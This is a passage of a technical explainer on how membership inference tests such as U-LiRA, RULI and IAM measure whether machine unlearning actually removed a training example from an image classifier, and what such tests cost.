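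With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss test identified practically none. Their overall accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss test. Part of LiRA's advantage comes from also querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture.

### Adapting the test to unlearning

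LiRA's two hypotheses don't cover a model that trained on the photograph and then partly unlearned it, since such a model may resemble neither group of shadow models. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) described what was apparently the first adaptation of LiRA to this problem, and Hayes and colleagues developed U-LiRA along similar lines. For the rider's photograph, it works as follows:

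1. The tester draws a random training set that includes the photograph and trains a model on it.
2. The tester runs the company's unlearning method on this model to remove the photograph, and records φ for the photograph.
3. The tester trains another model on the same set without the photograph, and records φ again.
4. After many repetitions, the tester fits one Gaussian to the values from the unlearned models, with mean μ_u and standard deviation σ_u, and another to the values from the retrained models, with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r.
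5. The tester calculates φ for the company's actual model. If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this model trained on the photograph and then unlearned it is

P = N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(φ; μ_r, σ_r²)],

where N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height of the Gaussian at φ.

If unlearning were perfect, the two curves would coincide and P would be ½ for every example. A high P means the tester can tell that the photograph was once in the training data, which the deletion should have prevented.

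The two curves leave out a third possibility, that the company kept the photograph in training and did nothing. Hayes and colleagues added a third curve for this case, which did not make the test less accurate. Retained pictures were easy to recognise, and most errors confused forgotten pictures with unseen ones.

The tester needs data like the company's and knowledge of the training procedure and the unlearning method. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes attacks that a real adversary could carry out from membership tests meant for evaluation, which usually assume a tester with extensive knowledge. U-LiRA is mainly an evaluation tool, and the company is in the best position to run it.

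### Two photographs, two separations

U-LiRA can reveal more when the two curves are farther apart. If both have the same standard deviation and their means are d standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + d), the same formula as for finding a point in an average.

Suppose an imperfect unlearning method leaves a small trace of the rider's photograph and a large trace of the horse in fog. In this invented example, both curves for each picture have a standard deviation of 1.

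| | Rider's photograph | Horse in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ after retraining | 2.0 (a probability of 0.88) | −2.0 (0.12) |
| Average φ after unlearning | 2.5 (0.92) | 1.0 (0.73) |
| Separation in standard deviations | 0.5 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 3% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio for a typical unlearned model | 1.13 | 90 |

The last row shows how strong the evidence is when the company's model gives exactly the average value for an unlearned model. That value is 90 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining for the horse in fog, but only 1.13 times as likely for the rider's photograph, which would raise the probability of unlearning from 50% to 53%. No test that uses only this value of φ could do better.

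With these numbers, no single cut-off works well for both pictures. The best cut-off for the horse in fog is −0.5, halfway between its two averages, but using it for the rider's photograph would wrongly flag more than 99% of correctly retrained models. The best cut-off for the rider's photograph is 2.25, which would miss about 89% of the failed deletions of the horse in fog.

### What U-LiRA found on CIFAR-10

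Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They made 40 copies of each network and used an unlearning method to remove a different random set of 200 pictures from each copy, always from the same class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 pictures in the class, they fitted the curves to 128 shadow models that had unlearned the picture and 128 that had never been trained on it.

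The comparison uses the most successful of several population tests implemented from earlier studies. This test trains a simple classifier on half of the forgotten pictures and half of the unseen ones to tell them apart by their losses, then applies it to the remaining pictures. It has an advantage over U-LiRA because it learns its rule from the model under test.

Before any unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, the two best methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population test's. If the population test had been right 54% of the time, for example, U-LiRA would have been right 58% to 62% of the time. The population test's result alone could therefore wrongly suggest that these methods had removed nearly everything.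 Hayes and colleagues also ran both tests on a language model and again found a large difference between them.

The effect of unlearning varied widely between pictures, which these averages don't show. Hayes and colleagues calculated how much unlearning changed each picture's predicted probability of having been in the training data, averaged over 100 models. With most methods, the probability fell for a large share of the pictures, but every method left some pictures more exposed than before. The method CF-k, which retrains only the last part of the network, barely changed the probability for most pictures, though Hayes and colleagues note that it might behave differently if different layers were retrained.

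### Testing one example by deleting 200

The U-LiRA algorithm is written for removing one example, but Hayes and colleagues removed 200 at a time in their experiment. Repeating the algorithm separately for each of 5,000 pictures would take far more training, so they used every unlearned model to provide a measurement for all the pictures. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this version Efficient U-LiRA.

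The curve for a forgotten picture shows what happens when 199 other pictures from its class are removed with it. Unlearning the others may raise or lower the model's confidence on that picture. Deleting only the rider's photograph would not have this side effect.

Second, the algorithm compares unlearned models with retrained ones, but in the experiment both curves came from unlearned models. The "unseen" curve for a picture came from models that had never trained on it but had unlearned other pictures. The results therefore show how well forgotten pictures can be told apart from unseen ones after unlearning. They would not reveal a change that affected both groups equally, even if it made the model very different from a retrained one.

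### Why some examples stay exposed

Hayes and colleagues give two explanations for U-LiRA's success. One is that an unlearning method removes examples at different speeds but stops at the same moment for all of them. SCRUB, for instance, chooses the stopping point at which accuracy on the forget set is closest to accuracy on unseen pictures of the same kind. That point can be right on average while the model's confidence is still too high on some pictures and already too low on others.

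Too little confidence in a deleted example also makes the deletion detectable. Suppose that retrained models give the rider's photograph an average φ of 2, and that the original model gives it 7. As the unlearning method lowers this value, the photograph becomes harder to detect until φ reaches about 2. If the method continues until φ is −1, the curves are again three standard deviations apart, and the test is as accurate as it was for the horse in fog. In their language-model experiment, random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning and became easy to detect again with further passes.

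U-LiRA can detect this over-unlearning because it compares the heights of two curves, so a suspiciously low value counts as evidence just as a high one does. The offline version of LiRA saves computation by training shadow models only on data that excludes the example, but it tests only for unusually high confidence, so it would classify an over-unlearned photograph as one the model had certainly never seen. Population tests based on confidence have the same flaw, which is why SalUn could appear to do better than exact retraining on one of them.

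One possible remedy is to stop unlearning at a different time for each example. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple form of this on the language model, but U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%, because continuing to unlearn some examples also affected those that had already reached their target.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, set different targets for pictures the original model is confident about and for those near the boundary between two classes. After they removed about a tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forget set was within 0.17 percentage points of test accuracy, compared with 0.63 points for the retrained model, so by this measure the method did better than retraining. Yet the U-LiRA attack had an AUC of 74.9%, which was the lowest for any unlearning method they tested but far above the 50% that perfect unlearning would give.

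The other explanation is random variation between runs. For one picture whose two curves were well separated, Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models on the picture and then made each one unlearn it, varying only the order of the batches. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 0.9 that the picture had been in the training data. But for ten of the 100 models it wrongly concluded that the model had never trained on the picture, and it made similar errors on models that never had.

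Retrained models vary too, so variation alone is not a fault of unlearning. If the two curves coincided, it would make no difference which run the company released. When they differ, the same procedure can leave the rider exposed in one run and well hidden in the next. Variation also limits what a tester can conclude from one model. If the test is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, a verdict of "forgotten" is nine times as likely when the picture has been forgotten as when it hasn't, and this was a picture for which the test worked well.

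### Effects on the pictures that stay

Unlearning one person's photograph can also affect people who never asked for a deletion. Hayes and colleagues measured how easily U-LiRA could recognise retained pictures before and after unlearning. SCRUB and SPARSITY made more than half of them easier to recognise. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set, made nearly 70% easier to recognise.

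A likely reason is that many unlearning methods continue training on the retain set to protect the model's accuracy. This extra training makes the model fit the retained pictures more closely and become more confident about them. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy in this stage.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also found that LiRA and two other membership tests did slightly better on the retained data after unlearning than before. A new attack that uses the outputs of both the original and the unlearned model did much better than all three. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that approximate unlearning harms the privacy of retained examples when the original model had no differential privacy.

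Unlearning methods may not be responsible for all of this. Earlier work on the privacy onion effect found that removing the most exposed examples from a training set can make others more exposed, even when the model is retrained from scratch. The *Auditing* paper also found that some retained examples failed its privacy criterion after exact retraining. To isolate the effect of an unlearning method, a tester would have to compare each retained picture's exposure with its exposure in retrained models, not only with its exposure before the deletion.

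### Do cheaper tests rank methods correctly?

U-LiRA needs so many models that most researchers would like to avoid it. One argument for using a weaker test is that it may still rank methods correctly, even if it makes them all look too good. Hayes and colleagues themselves found that the population test and U-LiRA ranked unlearning methods similarly. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) rely on this result in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, where they use simple membership tests to compare existing methods with and without an addition meant to improve them.

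*Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of 18 methods, offers some support. Two methods, MSG and CT, ranked highest on a low-compute population test across nine combinations of dataset and network. The researchers then ran U-LiRA on the best performers, using 640 models trained and unlearned on CIFAR-10, and found that MSG and CT resisted it too. But they did not run U-LiRA on the methods that did badly, so they could not have found a good method that the population test had ranked too low.

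Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that the choice of test can change how unlearning methods rank. They compared SalUn with another method, SFR-on, on CIFAR-100, and used a range of membership tests to measure how close each came to retraining. In the most accurate tests, SFR-on generally came closer when the forget set was one class, or 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn came closer when it was 50%. The size and sometimes the direction of the difference varied between tests. Tests that need little compute are therefore probably safe for finding large differences between methods, but not for choosing between two that are close.

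Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best method is good enough, and tests that need little compute are unreliable about individual pictures. When *Deep Unlearn* applied its population test to ten models retrained without the forget set, the test labelled the same 10% of the forget set as "forgotten" every time, though none of the models had trained on those pictures. The labels presumably reflected how hard the pictures were. If the rider's photograph were one of them, the test would report a trace of it even after a perfect deletion.

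Per-example tests are not always more accurate, however. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested membership for a random 5% of CIFAR-100 that was in the original model's training data but not in the retrained model's. LiRA was right 64.0% of the time, while a simple confidence cut-off, set separately for each class, was right 84.9% of the time. LiRA correctly classified 97.4% of the pictures as training data for the original model, but only 30.5% as unseen by the retrained one. A tester relying on LiRA would therefore have wrongly concluded that the retrained model had been trained on most of the deleted pictures.

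### Limits of the shadow models

The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment were easier to test than many real ones. They were right on only 73% of test pictures, partly because each trained on half of the data and partly because Hayes and colleagues left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies, to match earlier unlearning studies. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how much such choices matter for ordinary LiRA. They used 256 shadow models and trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways:

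| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier LiRA experiments | 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained network | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.52% |

The second and third models were more accurate but much harder to attack. Training on a picture raised their confidence in it by less, so LiRA had less to detect. Jebreel and colleagues did not study unlearning, but U-LiRA would probably detect less in such models too. If a company used a model like this, the rider's photograph would be better protected, but she would also find it harder to check whether the company had deleted it.

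They also found that a cut-off chosen with shadow models may not suit the target. In the second setting, they chose cut-offs meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. The set of pictures that LiRA flagged at such low rates also changed a lot from one run to the next.

Fitting the curves requires enough shadow models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used only three unlearned and three retrained models for "U-LiRA" results on removing a whole class. A standard deviation estimated from three values is typically off by almost half, compared with about 6% for the 128 values that Hayes and colleagues used. Results labeled "U-LiRA" can therefore come from tests of very different quality.

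Training more models does not help U-LiRA if the values of φ don't follow a bell curve. Suppose retrained models give a photograph an average φ of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, while half of the unlearned models give it a value close to 1 and the other half a value close to 3. The unlearned models also have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1. U-LiRA therefore fits the same curve to both groups and does no better than chance, even though a value of exactly 2 would be strong evidence of retraining.

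Hayes and colleagues built an artificial example of this kind, on which U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they replaced the Gaussians with kernel density estimates, which draw a smooth curve through the recorded values without assuming its overall shape. For a real CIFAR-10 image whose values had a long tail on one side, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They add that a model's owner could easily give its outputs a two-peaked pattern without retraining. A company could therefore get a good U-LiRA score by changing how its model outputs confidence, while the trace of the rider's photograph stayed in the weights.

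## Do the results depend on which examples are tested, and what does testing cost?

The result of a per-example test depends heavily on which examples the tester picks. Naderloui and colleagues applied U-LiRA to SCRUB on CIFAR-10. When the forgotten pictures were chosen at random from one class, the test identified 1.13% of them at a 1% false positive rate, barely better than guessing. With pictures that models tend to memorise, it identified 8.6%.

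This comparison comes from their work on RULI, one of the two main successors to U-LiRA. RULI focuses on the pictures that are hardest to remove. Wang and colleagues designed the other successor, IAM, to measure forgetting with far less computation.

### Leaking a photograph and failing to match retraining

A deletion can fail in two ways. Someone who queries the company's model may be able to tell that the rider's photograph was once in the training data, or the model's output for the photograph may differ from what retraining would give. RULI measures the two failures separately, as "privacy leakage" and "efficacy". For each picture, the tester needs shadow models of three kinds:

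| Shadow models | Trained on the photograph? | Unlearning afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Yes | Yes, of the photograph and other pictures |
| Held-out | No | Yes, of other pictures only |
| Retrained | No | No |

To measure leakage, the tester compares unlearned models with held-out ones. Both have been through unlearning, so they differ systematically only in whether they trained on the photograph. To measure efficacy, the tester compares unlearned models with retrained ones. This comparison also picks up any side effects of the unlearning method. As in U-LiRA, the score is the ratio of the two curves' heights, but RULI uses kernel density estimates instead of bell curves.

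Unlearning does have such side effects. Naderloui and colleagues plotted the held-out and retrained curves for 12 random pictures from one CIFAR-10 class. With three approximate unlearning methods, the two curves differed clearly for every picture, although neither kind of model had trained on that picture.

Suppose a method lowers the model's confidence on all unfamiliar horses from about 0.95 to about 0.70, and on the forgotten horses to the same level. An outsider could not tell the rider's photograph from one the company never had, but the output would be far from a retrained model's. The method ℓ1-sparse, which removes small weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set, seems to behave somewhat like this. On vulnerable pictures, RULI's leakage test was right 54.4% of the time and its efficacy test 81.1%. A general change in the model's confidence would also raise the second figure,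 so it doesn't prove that traces of the pictures remained.

The rider would probably care more about leakage. But the usual definition of unlearning requires the model to match a retrained one, so a method that passes only the leakage test does not meet that definition.

### Choosing pictures that are hard to forget

Naderloui and colleagues looked for vulnerable pictures by training 256 shadow models and running ordinary LiRA, without any unlearning. They called a picture vulnerable if LiRA could identify it as training data at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Of 25,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 627 (2.5%) were vulnerable. They called another 16,586 protected because LiRA did little better than chance on them. On CIFAR-100, 10.3% of the pictures were vulnerable.

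They then varied the pictures and the test separately. These are the leakage results for SCRUB, averaged over ten runs:

| Pictures tested | Test | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from one class | U-LiRA | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| Random, from one class | RULI | 53.32% | 1.7% |
| Vulnerable, mixed with protected ones | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| Vulnerable, mixed with protected ones | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |

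Changing the pictures affected the results much more than changing the test. Naderloui and colleagues produced the U-LiRA figures with their own implementation of the test. The two sets of pictures differ in more than vulnerability, since one comes from a single class and the other mixes easy and hard pictures. The researchers also tuned the unlearning methods separately for each kind of forget set.

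The mixture itself seems to matter. In another experiment, they used RULI on four methods and several forget sets. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR:

| Method | Random pictures | Vulnerable pictures alone | Vulnerable pictures in a mixed set | Protected pictures in the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA+ | 7% | 6% | 22.75% | 0.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.48% | 1.59% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.53% | 0.0% |
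| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.06% |

GA+, which raises the loss on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set, leaked far more when the vulnerable pictures were mixed with protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients over a whole batch lets the easy pictures weaken the update needed to remove a hard one. To test this, they sorted the forget set by memorisation so that each batch contained pictures of similar difficulty. SCRUB's TPR then fell to 3%. A company could try sorting its forget set the same way if it could estimate memorisation.

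For the mixed set, accuracy on the forgotten pictures differed from the retrained model's by 7.75 points with GA+ and 7.5 points with SCRUB. The methods would seem about equal from these gaps alone, but GA+ exposed 22.75% of the vulnerable pictures and SCRUB exposed 8.53%.

The percentages in this table are rough because they come from a single run of training and unlearning. SCRUB's figure is 8.53% here and 11.8% in the previous table, which averages ten runs. In the experiments where Naderloui and colleagues planted vulnerable pictures as canaries, they held out 250 of them, so a 1% false positive rate allowed only two or three false alarms. Small changes in the method's settings also had large effects. When they used the CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100 with one fewer unlearning step, the TPR rose to 24.5%.

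### From the worst cases to typical ones

A low average and a high rate among vulnerable pictures can both be true of the same method. Suppose a test catches 8.6% of the vulnerable pictures and does no better than guessing on the rest. If 2.5% of a random forget set is vulnerable, the overall rate is

0.025 × 8.6% + 0.975 × 1% ≈ 1.2%,

which is close to the 1.13% that U-LiRA found for random pictures. The calculation is only approximate, because each experiment set its cut-off on its own group of pictures.

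The rider's photograph is probably one of the protected pictures. If so, 8.6% would be far too high an estimate of her risk, while 1.13% would be too low for the owner of the horse in fog. Neither person can learn much from the published figure without knowing which group their picture is in.

Vulnerable pictures are still worth testing because they give a leakage test a real chance to find a failure. About two thirds of the CIFAR-10 pictures are so well protected that LiRA can hardly detect them even before unlearning, so a method that did nothing would pass the test on them. But the choice of vulnerable pictures is uncertain. Naderloui and colleagues chose theirs from one round of LiRA, and Jebreel and colleagues found that the pictures LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change a lot between runs.

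Testing only vulnerable pictures can miss others that become more exposed after unlearning. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* used 500 models to estimate each picture's exposure before and after unlearning. A small share of the forgotten pictures became more exposed, and this was more common when the forget set held the least exposed pictures than when it held the most exposed ones. The least exposed pictures have little room to become less exposed. Part of the difference may also be regression to the mean, since a picture chosen for an unusually low estimate will tend to get a higher one the next time.

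The choice of examples matters for the retain set too. After Naderloui and colleagues used SCRUB to remove pictures from CIFAR-10, accuracy on the whole retain set was 97.58%, close to the 99.79% for retraining. On the vulnerable pictures that were supposed to stay, accuracy was 70.10% with SCRUB and 45.10% with ℓ1-sparse, compared with 96.19% for retraining. If the company used one of these methods to fulfil the rider's request, the model might stop recognising the horse in fog, even though the horse's owner had not asked for anything to be removed.

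### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The organisers of the 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also had to weigh typical examples against the worst ones. More than 1,100 teams tried to remove people's photographs from a model that guessed age from faces. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and the organisers kept all of a person's pictures on the same side of the split. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) gives the scoring method:

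1. Retrain 512 models without the forget set and produce 512 unlearned models with the team's method.
2. For each forgotten picture, record one number from each model's output. Try many decision rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones.
3. Keep the rule that separates them best, and convert its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) into

   ε = max{ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)},

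   where δ is a small allowance for rare failures.
4. Give the picture 1 point if ε is below 0.5, half a point if it is below 1, a quarter if it is below 1.5, and so on.
5. Average the points over the forget set, then multiply by the ratios of the unlearned models' retain and test accuracy to those of the retrained models.

If δ is 0 and the best rule for the rider's photograph is wrong 40% of the time in each direction, ε is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the photograph gets a score of one point, the full amount. If the best rule for the horse in fog is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, ε is 2.2 and the picture gets a score of a sixteenth of a point.

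The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set as the score, but rejected it because it might be too pessimistic and would not distinguish between methods that were equally bad in the worst case. The score they used instead is an average, so it can hide a few complete failures.

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues later found, in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), that several of the best entries scored higher than established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn, though only the entrants had designed their methods to do well on this particular score. They also found that methods with similar accuracy gaps could have very different forgetting scores, much as Naderloui and colleagues later found for GA+ and SCRUB.

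The most rigorous version of this scoring uses new models for every repetition. With 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models per repetition, 20 repetitions require 20,480 of each. Triantafillou and colleagues got much the same ranking from versions that reused models, except for the version used in the competition, which started every unlearning run from a single original model and underestimated one of the best entries.

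### Measuring forgetting with one shadow model

Wang and colleagues designed IAM on the principle that a test of unlearning should not cost more than retraining. The company already has one useful model for free, the original, which shows how a model responds to the photograph after training on it. IAM adds a single shadow model that never trained on the photograph, and estimates where the unlearned model lies between the two:

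1. Take the probability p that each of the three models gives to the correct label, and convert it to a response r = −ln(−ln p), which grows with confidence. A small constant keeps r finite when p is close to 1.
2. Place 100 evenly spaced levels between the shadow model's response and the original model's.
3. Fit a skewed bell curve, called a Gumbel distribution, at each level except the last. Calculate the probability q_i that the unlearned model's response is higher than a random draw from the curve at level i.
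4. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to levels closer to the original model:

   score = Σ i·q_i / Σ i.

Wang and colleagues used this score for whole-class deletions, where 0 is the response to new data and 1 is the original model's fit. Suppose the original model gives the horse in fog a probability of 0.99, the shadow model 0.12 and the unlearned model 0.73. The responses are 4.60, −0.75 and 1.16, so the unlearned model is about 36% of the way from the shadow model to the original. If the curves were very narrow, the weights would make the score about 0.36², or 0.13, so a score of 0.13 doesn't mean that 13% of the picture's influence remains.

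One shadow model is not enough to measure how much the response to this picture varies between training runs, so IAM uses the variation across different pictures instead. This is a rough approximation if the response to the picture is unusually stable or unstable. Unlike U-LiRA, IAM also cannot detect excessive forgetting. If the unlearned model gave the horse in fog a probability of 0.001, IAM's score would be close to 0, which would look like perfect removal.

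Wang and colleagues compared several tests using one shadow model each. After the exact removal of 500 random pictures, IAM had the highest AUC, 67.1% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a removed picture still scores higher than a retained one about a third of the time. They report that IAM kept its lead when the other tests had more than 100 shadow models. But none of those models had been trained on the pictures, and the full version of LiRA also needs many that have.

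To test IAM's score on partial forgetting, Wang and colleagues needed pictures with known degrees of influence. They continued training ten shadow models on the original model's data until each matched the original's accuracy, saving 20 checkpoints along the way. They gave every training picture a reference score of 1/20 at the first checkpoint, 2/20 at the second, and so on. IAM's scores had a rank correlation with the reference scores of 0.480 on CIFAR-10 and 0.713 on CIFAR-100, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Online LiRA reached 0.247 and 0.637.

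These correlations are weaker evidence about individual pictures than they seem. All the pictures at a checkpoint have the same reference score, so the correlations show whether IAM's scores rise as training proceeds, but not whether IAM ranks pictures correctly within one model. Easy pictures probably reach their final confidence long before hard ones, which would lower the correlation of even a perfect test. Unlearning methods also don't necessarily retrace training in reverse.

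*SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses no shadow models. It treats the network's internal features for the forget set as a mixture of features from retained and unseen pictures, and estimates the share ρ that resemble unseen ones. It also argues that a failed membership test does not prove forgetting, because an unlearned picture may resemble neither retained nor unseen pictures. However, ρ describes a whole set, so it cannot be estimated for a single picture.

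### Counting the training runs

Published compute figures are hard to compare because they cover different numbers of examples. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* reports that online LiRA takes about 4.8 GPU hours for one CIFAR image, using 512 shadow models at about half a minute each. Sharing those models across all 50,000 images would cut this to about a third of a second per image, but the paper found that sharing models so widely made the attack less effective.

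The paper's own test, A-LiRA, takes about half a GPU hour per picture. It trains only two shadow models, one with the picture and one without, and estimates the two curves by showing each model 100 shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of the picture. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 70.3%, compared with 70.6% for online LiRA. But differences between copies of a picture are not the same as differences between training runs, so the curves may be too narrow or too wide for some pictures.

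Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 target pictures, with 30 unlearned shadow models for each, takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model with U-LiRA, and 36 times as much with RULI. RULI saves computation by giving each shadow model many targets at once, some to keep, some to unlearn and some to hold out.

The figure of 36 may be too low for a complete test. It equals 30 shadow models at 1.2 times the usual compute each. But a picture needs 90 models to take each of the three roles 30 times, and the main image experiments used 90. At the same rate, these would take 108 times as much compute as training one model normally. The estimate also appears to leave out the 256 models used to find the vulnerable pictures, though a company would need to train those only once.

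### When a test costs more than retraining

Such a test makes little sense for a single request. A company that can do 36 training runs to check whether the rider's photograph still affects its model could instead retrain once without the photograph, and would then not need the check. Triantafillou and colleagues also argue that an evaluation that takes much more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning.

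The cost might be worth paying if one evaluation covered many deletions. Suppose unlearning takes 20% as long as retraining, the approximate limit in the NeurIPS competition, so that each request saves 0.8 of a training run. If a shadow model costs as much as retraining, we can estimate how many requests it takes to recover the cost of a test:

| Test | Cost in training runs | Requests needed to recover it |
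|---|---|---|
| IAM, with a reusable shadow model | 1 | 2 |
| RULI, as reported | 36 | 45 |
| U-LiRA, as reported | 270 | 338 |
| NeurIPS competition scoring | 614 | 768 |

The competition's 614 is 512 retraining runs plus 512 unlearning runs, each counted as 20% of a retraining run. If the company used SISA, which reduces the compute needed for exact deletion, it would need more requests before the compute saved matched the compute used for testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training even one shadow model may take more compute than exact unlearning. But they found that IAM's shadow model could be trained on somewhat different data. With one trained on CINIC-10, the AUC for random deletions on CIFAR-10 fell only from 67.1% to 64.8%, so a company could train the shadow model in advance and keep using it.

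Spreading the cost of testing over many requests also requires a method that worked on the tested examples to keep working on later requests. Triantafillou and colleagues tried the competition methods on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, with little or no retuning, and only some of them still did better than older methods. This result and the sensitivity to settings that Naderloui and colleagues found suggest that a company should repeat the evaluation when its data or model changes. Repeating it adds to the cost, so the company needs more requests to spread the cost over.

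Tests that need a lot of computation are easier to justify when they check a claim about an unlearning method that many companies might use. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly train a model on a random half of a group of candidate batches, unlearn those batches, and then guess from the result which ones the model had trained on. If the guesses are right often enough, the researchers can reject the claim that the method's ε is below a certain value, at a chosen confidence level. The lower bounds on ε were very small for methods with formal guarantees, which is consistent with those guarantees. For other methods, including fine-tuning on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50. Such large values come from guessing about many batches at once, so they don't measure how exposed any single picture is.

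A company could also use tests that take a lot of compute to decide how to handle each request. It could train the 256 LiRA models once and sort its training pictures by vulnerability. It would then use approximate unlearning for protected pictures, which probably include the rider's, and retrain for vulnerable ones like the horse in fog. The sorting would become less reliable over time, because removing some pictures can make others more vulnerable.

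## Can an outsider verify a deletion from the released model alone?

The tests so far require training models, which the rider cannot do because she has neither the other 49,999 training pictures nor the computers to train on them. She has her photograph, and she can send pictures to the company's classifier and read the ten probabilities it returns. The company tells her it has deleted her photograph, and she wants to know whether that is true.

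### One model is one draw

The company's model is a single draw from the distribution of models trained without the photograph if the company retrained, or of models trained with it if the company ignored the rider's request. P_deleted and P_kept are the distributions of answers the rider would see in these two cases.

Any test she uses amounts to choosing a set S of answers that would lead her to accuse the company. She can then make two kinds of error:

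- She accuses a company that did delete the photograph, with probability P_deleted(S).
- She clears a company that kept it, with probability 1 − P_kept(S).

The two error rates add up to 1 − [P_kept(S) − P_deleted(S)]. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that the difference in brackets can take for any choice of S. Therefore

false accusations + missed failures ≥ 1 − TV.

Someone who never accuses anybody has error rates of 0% and 100%, so a test whose errors add up to 100% is worthless. The invented memorisation figures for the two horse pictures give these limits for a test that uses only the model's top answer:

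| Picture | Correct if the company kept it | Correct if the company deleted it | TV | Lowest possible sum of the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rider's photograph | 100% | 97% | 0.03 | 97% |
| Horse in fog | 100% | 12% | 0.88 | 12% |

If the rider accuses the company whenever the model answers "horse", she will catch every ignored request but also accuse 97% of honest companies. With the same rule, the owner of the horse in fog would accuse only 12% of honest companies.

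Sending more pictures can raise the TV, because the two cases may differ more in their answers to many queries together than in a single answer. A point that can't be detected from any single number can be detected from an average of 500,000 independent ones. But the rider would have to know how each answer would change without her photograph, and she has no retrained models to learn this from. Even if she had the weights, the TV between the two distributions of weights would limit how well she could do, and nobody can calculate that TV for a large network.

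Additional models would help much more than additional queries, but a company normally releases only one. Suppose the company retrained several times and let the rider test every model, and she accused it only if they all answered "horse". She would need 99 models to bring her false accusation rate below 5%, since 0.97⁹⁹ is 0.049, while the owner of the horse in fog would need two.

### Finding no trace

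The same limit makes a negative result weak evidence of deletion. If the rider wants to accuse at most 5% of honest companies, the errors in the table imply that she will miss at least 92% of ignored requests. Her test will then find no trace after 95% of real deletions and at least 92% of ignored requests, so finding no trace would raise the probability of deletion from 50% to no more than about 51%.

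For the horse in fog, a wrong answer is good evidence of deletion, because models trained on the picture almost never give one. Failure to detect an example is therefore evidence of deletion only if the test would probably have detected the example in a model still trained on it. The rider can partly check this by running her test before she asks for the deletion. If the test misses her photograph while the company openly has it in the training set, a miss after the request is no evidence that the photograph was removed.

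A dishonest provider can also satisfy some checks without deleting anything, as Xue and colleagues warn.

### False accusations and natural examples

The rider also needs to know how often her test would wrongly flag an honest company. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) covers a closely related case, in which someone wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on their data. The false positive rate here is the probability that the test flags this particular example, across all the models that could result from training without it. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train such models, which an outsider usually cannot do.

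Running the test on other pictures that the company cannot have used is not an adequate substitute, because it measures how often the test flags different pictures on one model. The rider needs to know how often the test would flag one picture across many models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two rates differ widely. Suppose a model that never trained on the target has a loss of 0 on it half of the time and a loss of 1 the other half, depending on chance in training, and always has a loss of 1 on every other unseen example. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will flag none of the other examples, so its false positive rate seems to be zero, but the true rate for the target is 50%.

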